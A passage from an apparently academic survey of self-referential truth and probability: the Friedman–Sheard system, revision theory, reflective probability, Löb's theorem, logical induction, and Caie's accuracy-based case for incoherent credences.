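The Friedman–Sheard system, FS, also meets all of McGee's conditions. Under its axioms, a negation is true if and only if the negated sentence is not, a disjunction is true if and only if at least one disjunct is, and similarly for the other connectives and the quantifiers. Its rules let the agent move in either direction between a proof of φ and a proof that φ is true. Gorbow (2025), in *Development Processes*, lists among its attractions that FS proves that truth obeys classical logic and proves the T-biconditionals that a Tarskian hierarchy would allow. But FS is ω-inconsistent, so it has no model whose numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on.

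Cieśliński and colleagues restore such a model by replacing the quantifier law with a weaker principle that covers only sentences that don't mention truth. An agent that uses the weaker principle can no longer infer the truth of a generalisation from the truth of its instances.

Gorbow keeps all of FS but changes what it means to endorse it. He treats truth as a dynamic predicate, whose extension changes across a series of states. These states are the finite stages of a revision sequence over ordinary arithmetic. A sentence holds "teleologically" if the process can reach a state such that the sentence holds in that state and all later ones. Gorbow shows that every theorem of FS holds in this sense.

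Let FSₙ be the part of FS whose proofs use each of its two rules at most n − 1 times. By a known theorem, an extension for "true" satisfies FSₙ over the standard natural numbers if and only if it results from revising some set n times. Every proof in FS is finite, so it belongs to some FSₙ, and its conclusion holds at state n and at every later state. In the D list, for instance, if the agent starts with an empty extension, "Dₙ is true" holds from state n + 1 onwards.

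Gorbow acknowledges that no state satisfies all the theorems at once, so the agent can only promise that each one will eventually hold. This is a coherent way to use FS without believing in non-standard numbers, but the set of theorems is still ω-inconsistent.

Gorbow's process describes the liar sentence λ better than an ordinary model of FS. Any ordinary model has to make λ true or false, and there are models of both kinds. In Gorbow's process, every state has later states where λ holds and later states where it doesn't. To avoid giving the truth-teller an arbitrary value, Gorbow runs separate copies of the process from all possible starting points. The truth-teller keeps one value within each copy, but that value differs between copies.

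### Two liars that agree by accident

A limit rule can also settle a judgement that nothing in the sentences themselves supports. Herzberger's rule gives two unrelated liars, λ₁ and λ₂, the same truth value at every stage from ω onwards, so "λ₁ is true if and only if λ₂ is true" becomes stably true. Under Gupta's 1982 rule, which returns unstable sentences to their initial values, the liars have the same value if and only if they started with the same value.

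The free limit rule allows sequences of both kinds. In some, the agent gives the two liars different values at a limit stage, so the claim that they agree isn't valid in T*. Yaqūb still objects to the sequences in which their agreement becomes stable, and calls it an "artifact". The objection has more force on his view than on Gupta and Belnap's, because if a particular revision sequence determines what is true, the agent can't use other sequences to rule out an accidental agreement.

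Yaqūb's constraints on limit stages exclude such sequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to a 1996 paper by André Chapuis for further discussion. The fully varied sequences that Gupta and Belnap suggested would also prevent the artefact. Both liars remain unstable, so the agent has to keep trying hypotheses on which one is true and the other is not.

### A false certainty about one's own probability

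An agent that satisfies the reflection principle can be certain of something false about itself. Let G be the threshold sentence with index 1, "My probability for G is below 1". We saw that the principle requires the agent to give G probability 1. The agent is therefore certain that its probability for G is below 1, when that probability is actually 1.

Threshold sentences with lower indices are also false about the agent, because it gives each sentence with index r a probability of exactly r, which is not below r. With r = 0.3 the error is minor, since the agent gives a false sentence a low probability. With r = 0.999 it is more serious. We can construct as many different threshold sentences as we like in arithmetic, and if the agent considers a thousand with this index, it expects 999 of them to be true when none is.

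Every probability the agent could give G involves a fault. If the agent gave G a probability below 1, G would be true, and the agent would fail to be certain of a truth about itself. That seems the milder fault, and it resembles the way Kripke's agent misses truths. But the reflection principle rules it out, so an agent with the self-knowledge that the principle guarantees must also be certain of a falsehood.

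The mistake is too small for the agent to measure. The agent is also certain, correctly, that its probability for G is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. It is wrong only about whether that probability is exactly 1 or falls short of 1 by less than any positive fraction.

MIRI called the original existence result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The drawback, proved in a later draft of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, is that any coherent probability that satisfies the reflection principle assigns probability 0 to the set of standard theories. A complete theory is standard if its arithmetic is that of the ordinary numbers and some function f, from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1, fits all its claims about P. That is, "a < P⌜φ⌝ < b" belongs to the theory exactly when f(φ) lies strictly between a and b.

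The proof uses G again.

1. The agent gives G probability 1, so theories that contain "P⌜G⌝ < 1" have a total weight of 1.
2. By reflection, for each n, theories that contain "P⌜G⌝ > 1 − 1/n" also have a total weight of 1.
3. Countable additivity says that the weight of a countable collection of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their weights. It follows that if countably many sets each have weight 1, so does their overlap. Theories that contain all the sentences in steps 1 and 2 therefore have weight 1.
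4. No standard theory contains all of them. For such a theory, f(G) would be a real number below 1 but above 1 − 1/n for every n.

Earlier we found that the agent must give some probability to theories with only non-standard models. This result shows that it gives them probability 1 in total. It can still be certain of every truth of ordinary arithmetic, because the existence proof lets us fix its probabilities for all sentences without P. We need the non-standard numbers to interpret its beliefs about its own probabilities.

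The theorem depends on countable additivity. If weights need only add up over finitely many non-overlapping sets, the agent can put all its weight on standard theories. We choose a reflective probability p that is certain of every sentence common to all standard theories, and give the set of standard theories containing φ the weight p(φ). If φ and ψ belong to the same standard theories, those common sentences prove them equivalent, so p gives them the same probability and the weights are well defined.

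These weights are not countably additive. We can group the standard theories by whether their value for P⌜G⌝ is from 0 up to 1/2, from 1/2 up to 2/3, from 2/3 up to 3/4, and so on. By reflection, each group has weight 0, but together the groups contain every standard theory in which P⌜G⌝ is below 1, and the set of all those theories has weight 1. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that scepticism about countable additivity for subjective probability has a long history, so some philosophers would accept this distribution. But p is the same function as before, so the agent still gives G probability 1. Finite additivity gives the agent a standard picture of the numbers but doesn't correct its belief about itself.

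### Right instances and a wrong generalisation

T#, FS and reflective probability go wrong in the same way. In the table, "true" means "accepted by T#" in the first row and "provable in FS" in the second.

| Theory | Endorsed for every n | Also endorsed | What is so |
|---|---|---|---|
| T# | Dₙ is true | Some sentence in the list is not true | T# accepts the whole list |
| FS | γ followed by n uses of "is true" is true | One of these sentences is not true | FS proves them all |
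| Reflective probability | My probability for G is above 1 − 1/n | My probability for G is below 1, so for some n it is not above 1 − 1/n | The probability is 1 |

In each row, every instance is true of the agent, but the agent wrongly denies the generalisation they support. It can't discover the mistake by checking cases, because every case comes out right.

Any finite number of these judgements can be true together over the ordinary numbers. For T# and FS, they are true together at a suitable stage of revision. For reflective probability, a finite number of the claims about G can all be true of an agent whose probability for G is slightly below 1, such as 0.9999. The conflict appears only when we combine infinitely many instances with the generalisation.

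Cieśliński and colleagues prove that their countably additive system RKσ contains FS, in the sense that every theorem of FS translates into a theorem of RKσ. This explains why RKσ is ω-inconsistent, but the system still proves nothing false in ordinary mathematics.

The error in T# seems easier to avoid than the reflective agent's. An agent can switch from T# to T* and lose some laws about truth, but a reflective agent can't lower its probability for G without giving up the reflection principle. However, the reflective agent's error about G's probability is smaller than any positive fraction, while T# includes every sentence in the list and also the claim that at least one of them fails. Either error could matter to an agent that plans over an unlimited series of steps, since it might postpone an action at every step while remaining sure that it will act later.

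## Can an agent compute its settled judgements and vouch for them?

An agent can use its settled judgements only if it can find out what they are. Kripke's theory and the revision theory don't guarantee this, because they define their verdicts using infinite sets and transfinite sequences. If the ground model is ordinary arithmetic, no program can even list the sentences that are true at the least fixed point. Every sentence of plain arithmetic has a truth value there, so if a program could list the true ones, either the sentence or its negation would eventually appear. An agent could then decide any question of arithmetic by waiting for one of them, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

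### How hard the verdicts are to compute

Logicians classify sets of sentences by the quantifiers in their definitions. Each sentence has a number, so a set of sentences can be treated as a set of numbers. A sentence is a theorem if there is a proof of it, and a program can search for one. A Π¹₁ definition begins "for every set of numbers", and a Π¹₂ definition begins "for every set of numbers there is a set of numbers such that". The rest of each definition quantifies only over individual numbers. In 1986, John Burgess worked out the complexity of several theories of truth over arithmetic.

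| Verdicts | A sentence S belongs if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of an axiomatic theory | there is a proof of S | a program can list them |
| True at the strong Kleene least fixed point | S is in every set of sentences that meets Kripke's conditions | Π¹₁ |
| Categorically true (T*) | S is stably true in every revision sequence | Π¹₂ |

The Π¹₂ form arises because S fails to be categorically true if there is a revision sequence in which it isn't stably true. A set of numbers can encode a long enough stretch of that sequence, but we must also check that no set of the encoded stages descends without end. Failure therefore has the form "there is a set such that, for every set", and categorical truth has the form "for every set, there is a set such that". T* settles everything that the least fixed point settles and more, but its verdicts are harder to compute.

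A finite reasoner can still reach many of these verdicts. It can settle the three-sentence loop in three revisions, because it has to follow only three sentences. It can also prove some of what is true at the least fixed point from axioms that hold there. But no program can supply enough of these axioms to prove every verdict.

The same is true of circular definitions. Gupta and Belnap asked whether there is a complete calculus for either of their systems S* and S#, which apply the tests of T* and T# to any circularly defined predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kremer proved in 1993 that there is none for either. For one definition, the set of sentences valid in every ground model is at least Π¹₂ in both systems, and Aldo Antonelli showed that no definition gives a more complex set. Kremer's proof shows that revision can define every concept that has an inductive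 definition, which builds up a set in stages much as Kripke builds up the extension of "true". Finite definitions therefore have the complete calculus C₀ only because they are so restricted. In 2015 the encyclopedia still listed the complexity of the set of sentences that T* or T# validates in every ground model as an open problem.

Revision sequences resemble computations on a machine with infinite time. An infinite-time Turing machine runs through the ordinals. At a limit stage, each cell on its tape keeps its value if the value has stopped changing, and otherwise gets a fixed default. Herzberger's limit rule is the same, with sentences in place of cells and "out" as the default. Löwe and Philip Welch studied the connection. Such a machine can carry out a Herzberger revision over arithmetic. An ordinary computer can't complete stage 1, because that stage contains every truth of plain arithmetic.

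Reflective probabilities are easier to approach, though no program can compute one exactly. Suppose a program could compute, to any desired accuracy, a coherent probability that gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. It could then go through the sentences in order, adding either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first confirms has probability above 1/3 given the choices so far. The result would be a complete consistent theory containing arithmetic, which no program can produce, by the incompleteness theorem.

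A program can nevertheless find a reflective probability by trial and error. It can list the conditions that such a probability must meet, and finitely many of them are enough to exclude any candidate values that can't be part of a reflective probability. The program always keeps the earliest candidates it hasn't yet excluded, so its guess for each sentence eventually stays as close as we like to a fixed value, but it can't determine when this has happened. The task is easier than Kripke's because a reflective agent has to be certain only of the axioms of arithmetic, whereas Kripke's agent has to get every arithmetical truth right.

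### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent asserts exactly what its theory proves. To vouch for its own assertions, it would have to assert "If S is provable in my theory, then S" for every sentence S. By Löb's theorem, a theory containing ordinary arithmetic can prove this statement only for sentences it already proves, so a consistent theory can't prove it for every S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives the theorem from three conditions. Write □S for "S is provable in this theory".

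- If the theory proves S, it proves □S.
- The theory proves that if □(S → R) and □S, then □R.
- The theory proves that if □S, then □□S.

Now suppose that the theory proves □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B for which the theory proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. Since the theory proves B → (□B → A), it also proves that this conditional is provable. It follows that □B → (□□B → □A).
3. Because □B implies □□B, the theory proves □B → □A. With the assumption □A → A, this gives □B → A.
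4. But □B → A is equivalent to B, so the theory proves B. It therefore proves □B, and from □B → A it proves A.

The statement "If '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this statement also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent can thus vouch for a particular assertion only if it can prove that assertion anyway, and it can't endorse in advance everything that it or an identical successor may prove.

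In return, provability behaves unusually well as a self-predicate. If we read "true" as "provable", the truth-teller becomes "This sentence is provable", which is provable by Löb's theorem. In the three-sentence loop, if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable, so B is provable and A holds. The theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □A → A and therefore, by Löb's theorem again, A. It then proves B and refutes C, matching the verdicts of revision theory. The liar becomes Gödel's sentence, "This sentence is not provable", which is equivalent to the theory's consistency and can't be proved by a consistent theory.

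According to the encyclopedia, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that a sentence that refers to itself only inside claims about provability has an equivalent without the self-reference. Any two sentences that satisfy the same self-referential definition are provably equivalent. An algorithm can also decide which principles about provability hold for all sentences, as long as we state them using only □ and connectives such as "and" and "not". An agent can therefore compute a good deal about what it can prove about its own proofs.

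Löb's theorem applies because the agent can define "provable in my theory" in arithmetic, which requires knowing its own axioms. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) examines what happens when the agent knows less. A truthful machine that can do arithmetic and reflect on itself can't know both that it is truthful and which program it runs. Timothy Carlson proved that it can know, one sentence at a time, that it is truthful and that it runs some program, without knowing which. Alexander had shown that it can instead know exactly which program it runs, if it need not also know that it is truthful.

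Alexander extends these results to infinitely many theories that refer to one another. They can all know one another's programs while each vouches for the theories below it in a suitable ordering, provided the ordering has no infinite descending chain. An endless sequence of agents, each vouching for its successor, forms such a chain. With such a chain, the arrangement fails if the theories also know some basic facts about computable ordinals. Without that knowledge, some orderings with infinite descending chains work, though Alexander's proof doesn't construct one.

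### What a reflective agent can believe about itself

Löb's theorem has no direct counterpart for an agent that satisfies the reflection principle. The agent gives "0 = 1" probability 0, so it is certain that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 0.9. It is therefore certain of the conditional "If my probability for '0 = 1' is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", but this doesn't make it certain that 0 = 1.

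The agent can also be certain that its probabilities are coherent. We can adapt the earlier proof from Kakutani's theorem by requiring every member of f(p) to be certain of the sentence "P is coherent". f(p) is still non-empty, because the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers when we interpret P as p, which is coherent.

However, the agent can't believe that it satisfies the reflection principle. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and certain of arithmetic, and for all sentences φ and rational numbers a and b, whenever P⌜φ⌝ lies strictly between a and b, P gives probability 1 to the claim that it does". The last part is the inner form of the principle, stated in the agent's own language. An agent whose probabilities are coherent and satisfy the original principle must give R probability 0.

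1. Let G again be the sentence "My probability for G is below 1". We know that the original principle requires p(G) = 1.
2. Suppose that R and G are both true. Then P⌜G⌝ is below 1. By the inner principle, P gives probability 1 to the claim that P⌜G⌝ is below 1. That claim is equivalent to G, so P⌜G⌝ = 1, which contradicts G.
3. So R implies that G is false. The agent's probability for R can't be higher than its probability for "not G", which is 0.

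An agent therefore can't start with a small positive probability for R and increase it by conditioning on evidence. An agent that was certain of R would give G probability 0 while being wrongly certain that it gave G probability 1.

The agent can't endorse its self-knowledge as an exact general principle, but it can endorse an approximate version for each sentence separately. For any φ, any a and b, and any small positive margin ε, the agent is certain that if its probability for φ is between a and b, then it is at least 1 − ε sure that this probability is between a − ε and b + ε. If p(φ) does lie from a to b, then by reflection the agent is certain that P⌜φ⌝ is in the wider interval. By reflection again, it is certain that its probability for this claim is above 1 − ε, so it is certain of the "then" clause. If p(φ) is below a or above b, the agent is certain that the "if" clause is false.

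### The agent that always leaves it until later

Benja Fallenstein showed that an agent that trusts its later selves can procrastinate forever. In the example, an agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't mind when. At each step it presses the button unless it is certain that it will press it at a later step. Let L(n) be the sentence "I press the button at some step after n". The agent presses at step n if and only if P⌜L(n)⌝ is below 1, and the diagonal lemma lets us define the sentences L(n) to fit this rule.

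Suppose that the agent satisfies the reflection principle and that p(L(n)) is below 1 for some n.

1. L(n + 1) implies L(n), so p(L(n + 1)) is also below 1.
2. By reflection, the agent is certain that P⌜L(n + 1)⌝ is below 1.
3. It is therefore certain that it presses the button at step n + 1, which makes it certain of L(n).
4. So p(L(n)) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

Hence the agent is certain of L(n) for every n. It is always sure that it will press the button later, so it never presses it. Its beliefs are consistent, because they allow for a press at a non-standard step that comes after all the ordinary ones.

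A deadline fixes the problem. If step 100 is the last, the agent is certain at that step that it won't press the button later, so it presses it. At every earlier step it is certain, correctly this time, that it will press the button later.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced, gives up exact coherence at any particular time so that an algorithm can compute the agent's probabilities. Each day the agent announces a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, which we read as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. For example, by day n it may have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

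A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the announced prices. We value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that propositional logic allows, given the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound over time. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. "Efficiently computable" usually means that the time to compute the strategy for day n grows no faster than some power of n, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this choice isn't crucial.

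A trader can profit even from sentences that will never be decided. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and that a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. A trader who buys ten of each pays 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is published, the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars on every remaining assignment. To avoid such losses, the agent has to keep its prices for logically related sentences consistent with each other.

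The traders' strategies must depend continuously on the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "My price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and no price would stop the trader from trading. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The earlier existence proof for reflective probabilities handled the same discontinuity by allowing a range of values at the threshold.

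To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the efficient traders into one, adding more of them each day and keeping each within a budget. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm then sets prices so that the combined trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and a search can find rational prices close enough to them that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n under any assignment of truth values. Its total gain therefore never exceeds 1 dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market, and no efficient trader can.

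### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Each sentence's price converges, and the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. If a price didn't converge, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The agent also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

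The introspection theorem applies this kind of learning to the agent's own prices. It concerns an efficiently generated series of sentences φₙ, a range of prices for each day, and a margin that shrinks to 0. If the price of φₙ on day n is inside the range by more than the margin, the agent gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that the price is in the range. If the price is outside by more than the margin, the agent gives that claim a probability close to 0. The error in these probabilities shrinks to 0 as n grows. Unlike the reflection principle, the theorem works in both directions, because it doesn't cover prices within the margin of an endpoint.

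For threshold sentences, the theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues matches the reflective agent's answer. Let χₙ be the sentence "The price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". This price tends to 0.8 as n grows. If it stayed noticeably lower, χₙ would be true and traders would buy it, and if it stayed noticeably higher, χₙ would be false and they would sell it. The price must end up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on.

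A logical inductor is also well calibrated about these sentences, unlike the reflective agent, whose threshold sentences are all false. As the days pass, the proportion of χₙ so far that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8.

The theorem covers only thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, but similar reasoning applies when χₙ is the claim that its own price is below 1. The price must again tend to the threshold, since χₙ is true whenever its price is lower. But the price can't equal 1 on infinitely many days. A trader could sell one share at a price of 1 and reduce the amount steeply to zero just below that price, more steeply each day. Its losses on the days when χₙ is true would add up to a small fixed sum, and it would gain a dollar whenever the price was exactly 1. So χₙ is true on all but finitely many days, and the agent is nearly certain of it. The reflective agent was certain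 of the corresponding sentence G, which was false.

A logical inductor also trusts its later prices. Its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects on a given later day. Roughly speaking, conditional on later being more than 95% sure of φ, it is at least about 95% sure of φ. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Let φ be the sentence "My price for φ on that later day will be below 0.5". If the agent supposes that the price will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false. The theorem avoids this case by using suppositions whose weight rises gradually around a threshold. When the agent supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, its probability for φ is roughly 0.5.

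The agent's trust in its background theory has a similar limit. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent becomes nearly certain by day n that the theory has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. But its probability for "This theory is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. It can also learn to trust a stronger consistent theory in the same bounded way, so an agent that starts from arithmetic can learn to rely on set theory.

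### What holds only in the limit

These theorems describe eventual behaviour, so an agent can't use them to determine on day n whether its prices are good yet. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known convergence bounds are poor, and they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and has no way of choosing which questions to work on.

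We might want an agent to become certain of "Every number is F" as it checks more and more numbers and finds that they are all F. No computable method, however fast, can do this for every such generalisation and also have coherent probabilities in the limit. The introspection theorem is also limited to prices on particular days. Arithmetic can express the sentence "My price for this sentence will converge to a number below 1/2", but there may never be a day when the agent can check whether it is true.

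The difference between dated and undated claims also affects procrastination. Suppose a logical inductor presses the button on day n whenever it is less than 90% sure that it will press it between day n + 1 and day 2n. If it never pressed the button, each of these predictions would be false, and its theory could refute each one by calculating what the agent does on those days. The agent would learn the pattern and its probability for the predictions would fall towards 0, so it would press the button after all. If the prediction is only "I will press it some day", this argument fails. The prediction might be false without being refutable, in which case a trader who bet against it could never collect.

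## What should an agent believe when its belief changes the facts?

Alice will get a promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. She can't settle on any precise credence if she can see what it is. If it is below 1/2, she can tell that she will get the promotion, which supports a credence of 1, but if it is 1/2 or higher, she can tell that she won't, which supports a credence of 0. Her credence therefore alternates between 0 and 1 as she revises it. The reflection principle would let her settle on 1/2, but only by leaving her unsure whether her credence was below 1/2.

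One solution is to ask which credence would turn out best if Alice held it. Michael Caie did this in 2013 and concluded that her credences should be incoherent.

### Caie's argument from accuracy

Caie's argument modifies one that James Joyce published in 1998. Joyce treats accuracy as the aim of belief. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its claim (1 if true, 0 if false). For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that has a smaller error no matter which claims are true. An agent that wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to be coherent.

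Applied to Alice, Caie's version runs as follows.

1. Rational credences minimise inaccuracy.
2. The inaccuracy that matters is the one the credences have in the world that would be actual if the agent held them.
3. Alice minimises this inaccuracy with a credence of 1/2 that she will get the promotion and a credence of 1 that she won't.
4. These credences add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. Rationality therefore sometimes requires incoherence.

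In the third step, Alice's credence of exactly 1/2 isn't below 1/2, so she doesn't get the promotion. Her squared error is 0.25 for the first claim and 0 for the second. If she lowered the first credence she would get the promotion, and if she raised it she wouldn't, but either way that credence would be further from the truth than it is at 1/2. A coherent agent makes equal errors about a claim and its negation, so the best coherent pair is 1/2 and 1/2, with a total error of 0.5.

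The second premise is the controversial one. This table gives the total squared error for three pairs of credences.

| Credences in promotion and no promotion | Error if she gets it | Error if she doesn't | Error if she holds these credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The credences 1/4 and 3/4 have a smaller error than 1/2 and 1 whether or not Alice gets the promotion, so Joyce's argument rules out 1/2 and 1. But if she held 1/4 and 3/4, she would get the promotion and her error would be 1.125. On Caie's view, the error of 0.125 that those credences would have if she missed the promotion is irrelevant, because she can't hold them and also miss it.

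Campbell-Moore credits Caie with an unpublished result that the pair with the lowest squared error is also best on any other measure that depends only on the sizes of the errors and always falls when credences move closer to the truth.

It is hard to see how Alice could use these credences. She is certain, correctly, that she won't get the promotion, but she also has credence 1/2 that she will. If she is deciding whether to sign a more expensive lease, she should rely on her certainty and ignore the 1/2. She holds the 1/2 because any lower credence would change what her boss does, not because it estimates her prospects.

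### What else the criterion demands

Campbell-Moore replies that anyone who accepts Caie's criterion must accept much more than incoherence. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is at most 1/2". To satisfy the criterion, an agent must give it probability 1/2, which makes the sentence true and the squared error 0.25. The agent's probability is then at most 1/2, but the agent is only half sure of this, so introspection fails. Caie also argued for incoherence on the grounds that coherence conflicts with introspection, but an agent that gives up coherence to keep introspection still can't satisfy his accuracy criterion.

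The criterion can also require different credences in claims that are obviously equivalent, as Benja Fallenstein noticed in a case like this one. Suppose we score Alice only on "I will get the promotion" and "I will get the promotion or 0 = 1". Her best credences are 1/2 and 0, respectively. The credence of 1/2 again keeps the promotion from happening, which makes both claims false, so 0 is the most accurate credence in the second.

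Negative credences can also be the most accurate. Take the sentence "My probability for this sentence is above −1/4 and below 1/2". With a probability of 0, the sentence is true and the squared error is 1, while with a probability of −1/4, it is false and the squared error is only 0.0625. We could forbid negative credences, but Joyce's argument doesn't need a separate ban, because raising a negative credence to 0 brings it closer to both possible truth values.

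Finally, the recommendation can depend on how we measure error. Let δ be a sentence that is true if and only if either the agent's credence in δ is at most 0.5, or both its credence in δ is at most 0.6 and its credence in the negation of δ is at least 0.2. Two pairs of credences are candidates for the least error, depending on the measure, and δ is true if the agent holds either pair.

| Credences in δ and its negation | Squared error | Absolute error |
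|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Squared error favours the second pair, and absolute error, which adds up the gaps without squaring them, favours the first. A supporter of Caie could argue that one measure is correct, or that the right measure varies with the agent and the context. But if the language can describe enough conditions on credences, any pair whose squared error is below 0.5 on one of the two possible assignments of truth values is the best pair for some sentence. So no general law weaker than coherence could replace it as the standard for rational credences.

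### Should an agent choose beliefs by their consequences?

The odd results come from treating belief as an act whose effects we can compare. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein separate the inaccuracy of adopting a set of credences from the inaccuracy of the credences themselves, and Jennifer Carr draws a similar distinction. Konek and Levinstein argue that credences are good because they fit the world, and that making the world fit them doesn't make them better.

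Two cases from Hilary Greaves help to test this view. In her original version of the promotion story, Alice's boss is more likely, but not certain, to promote someone who lacks confidence. If Alice's credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In the other case, Leap, your chance of leaping across a chasm equals your credence that you will succeed. William James discussed a similar case in 1897. We can ask which credences support themselves, and which have the smallest expected squared error if the agent adopts them.

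| Case | Chance of success at credence x | Credences that support themselves | Credences with the smallest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves's promotion | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | x | all | 0 and 1 |
| Strict promotion rule | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | none | 1/2 |

In Leap, the expected error is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x², which simplifies to x(1 − x). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and highest when x is 1/2. An agent that chooses beliefs for their accuracy will therefore prefer to be certain, but it will be indifferent between certainty of success and certainty of failure. If it wants to cross the chasm, it has a practical reason to prefer certainty of success.

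In Leap, an agent that only checks whether its present credence supports itself will accept any value, because the chance of success matches the credence. At a credence of 0.3, for example, the chance is 0.3. In this respect Leap is like ordinary belief about tomorrow's rain, where holding a credence gives the agent no new evidence. This seems right as an account of evidence, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to build up their confidence before jumping.

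In a chapter of Nicolai and Stern's *Modes of Truth* (2021), Campbell-Moore says that Caie and Richard Pettigrew take the consequentialist side, while she agrees with Joyce, Konek and Levinstein. The disagreement is sharpest for Alice under the strict rule. Caie's pair is a reasonable answer if we ask which credences it would be useful to induce in her, but it fails as an account of what her evidence supports, because that evidence makes her certain that she won't get the promotion.

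### Judging a credence from the agent's current one

Unless we judge credences by what would happen if the agent adopted them, we need another standard. Campbell-Moore compares three standards by supposing that Alice currently has a credence of 1/3 in the promotion and 2/3 in its negation.

| What Alice minimises | Recommended credences |
|---|---|
| error if she adopted the new credences | 1/2 and 1 |
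| expected error, weighted by her current credences | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| error in the world that her current credences make actual | 1 and 0 |

The first is Caie's standard. The second is common in discussions of accuracy, and with squared error it implies that every coherent agent should keep its current credences. But an agent can meet this standard while being wrong about itself. In Campbell-Moore's example, Sophie is certain that a coin has landed tails and certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Her credences are coherent, so she expects them to be the most accurate available, even though she is wrong about her own credence in heads.

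Campbell-Moore therefore adopts the third standard. Alice can see that her credence is 1/3, so she knows she will get the promotion, and she should judge any alternative by its accuracy in that world. Konek and Levinstein similarly argue that an agent that knows the chances should use them to estimate inaccuracy, even if its own credences differ.

If an agent is also unsure about other facts, the earlier operation Θ returns the credences with the smallest expected squared error. One of the revision rules in Campbell-Moore's thesis uses Θ at each step, so each revision under that rule is the agent's best attempt to reduce its inaccuracy, judged by its current credences.

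Alice's attempts never end, because once she adopts credences of 1 and 0, the same standard recommends 0 and 1. The standard explains why each step is reasonable, but it doesn't give her a credence to act on. Kripke's approach does produce a stopping point. If we score an undefined sentence as 0 when setting the lower end of an interval and as 1 when setting the upper end, the states that minimise inaccuracy when judged from those states themselves are exactly the fixed points. Alice then stops at the interval from 0 to 1.

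### Why Alice should be careful about bets

The other well-known argument for coherence concerns bets. Suppose an agent with credence 0.7 in a claim will pay up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and will sell such a ticket for 70p or more. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers fair individually but that together guarantee it a loss. In the ordinary setting, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's credences are incoherent.

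Under the strict promotion rule, every credence exposes Alice to a sure loss. At 0.7 she buys the ticket for 70p, misses the promotion and loses 70p. At 0.2 she sells the ticket for 20p, gets the promotion and pays out £1, so she loses 80p. The smallest loss is 50p, at a credence of 1/2. A guaranteed loss therefore can't show that Alice is irrational, unless her situation makes rationality impossible.

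Caie suggests that an agent should minimise its possible loss. Campbell-Moore argues that this advice needs to be more precise, because no credences minimise the loss on every collection of bets. Caie's pair of credences, 1/2 and 1, is best for single tickets, since Alice loses 50p on the promotion ticket and breaks even on the other. But she would pay £1.50 for the two tickets together, when exactly one of them will pay out £1. With coherent credences, she would break even on the two tickets together but do worse on them separately.

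One repair is to minimise the average guaranteed loss on single £1 tickets. Campbell-Moore shows that this amounts to Caie's accuracy criterion with absolute error. Minimising squared error can lead to different credences, as we saw with δ, so someone who uses squared error can't always follow both of Caie's suggestions.

Campbell-Moore instead rejects the assumption that an agent should bet at its credences. Philosophers had already found other exceptions, for example when the bookmaker knows more than the agent, or when whether the bet is offered correlates with whether the claim is true. It makes sense for Alice not to bet at her credence, because her boss reacts to her confidence and not to her prices. If her credence is 0.2 and she knows that it is, she also knows the ticket will pay £1, so she shouldn't sell it for 20p.

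Keeping prices apart from credences protects Alice from her boss's rule, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. If we define a credence as a willingness to bet, she can't separate the two. Even if she can, as Campbell-Moore points out, we can construct a sentence about her prices, such as "My fair price for a £1 ticket on this sentence is below 50p", and no price for that ticket is safe.

### What can she do with a set of credences?

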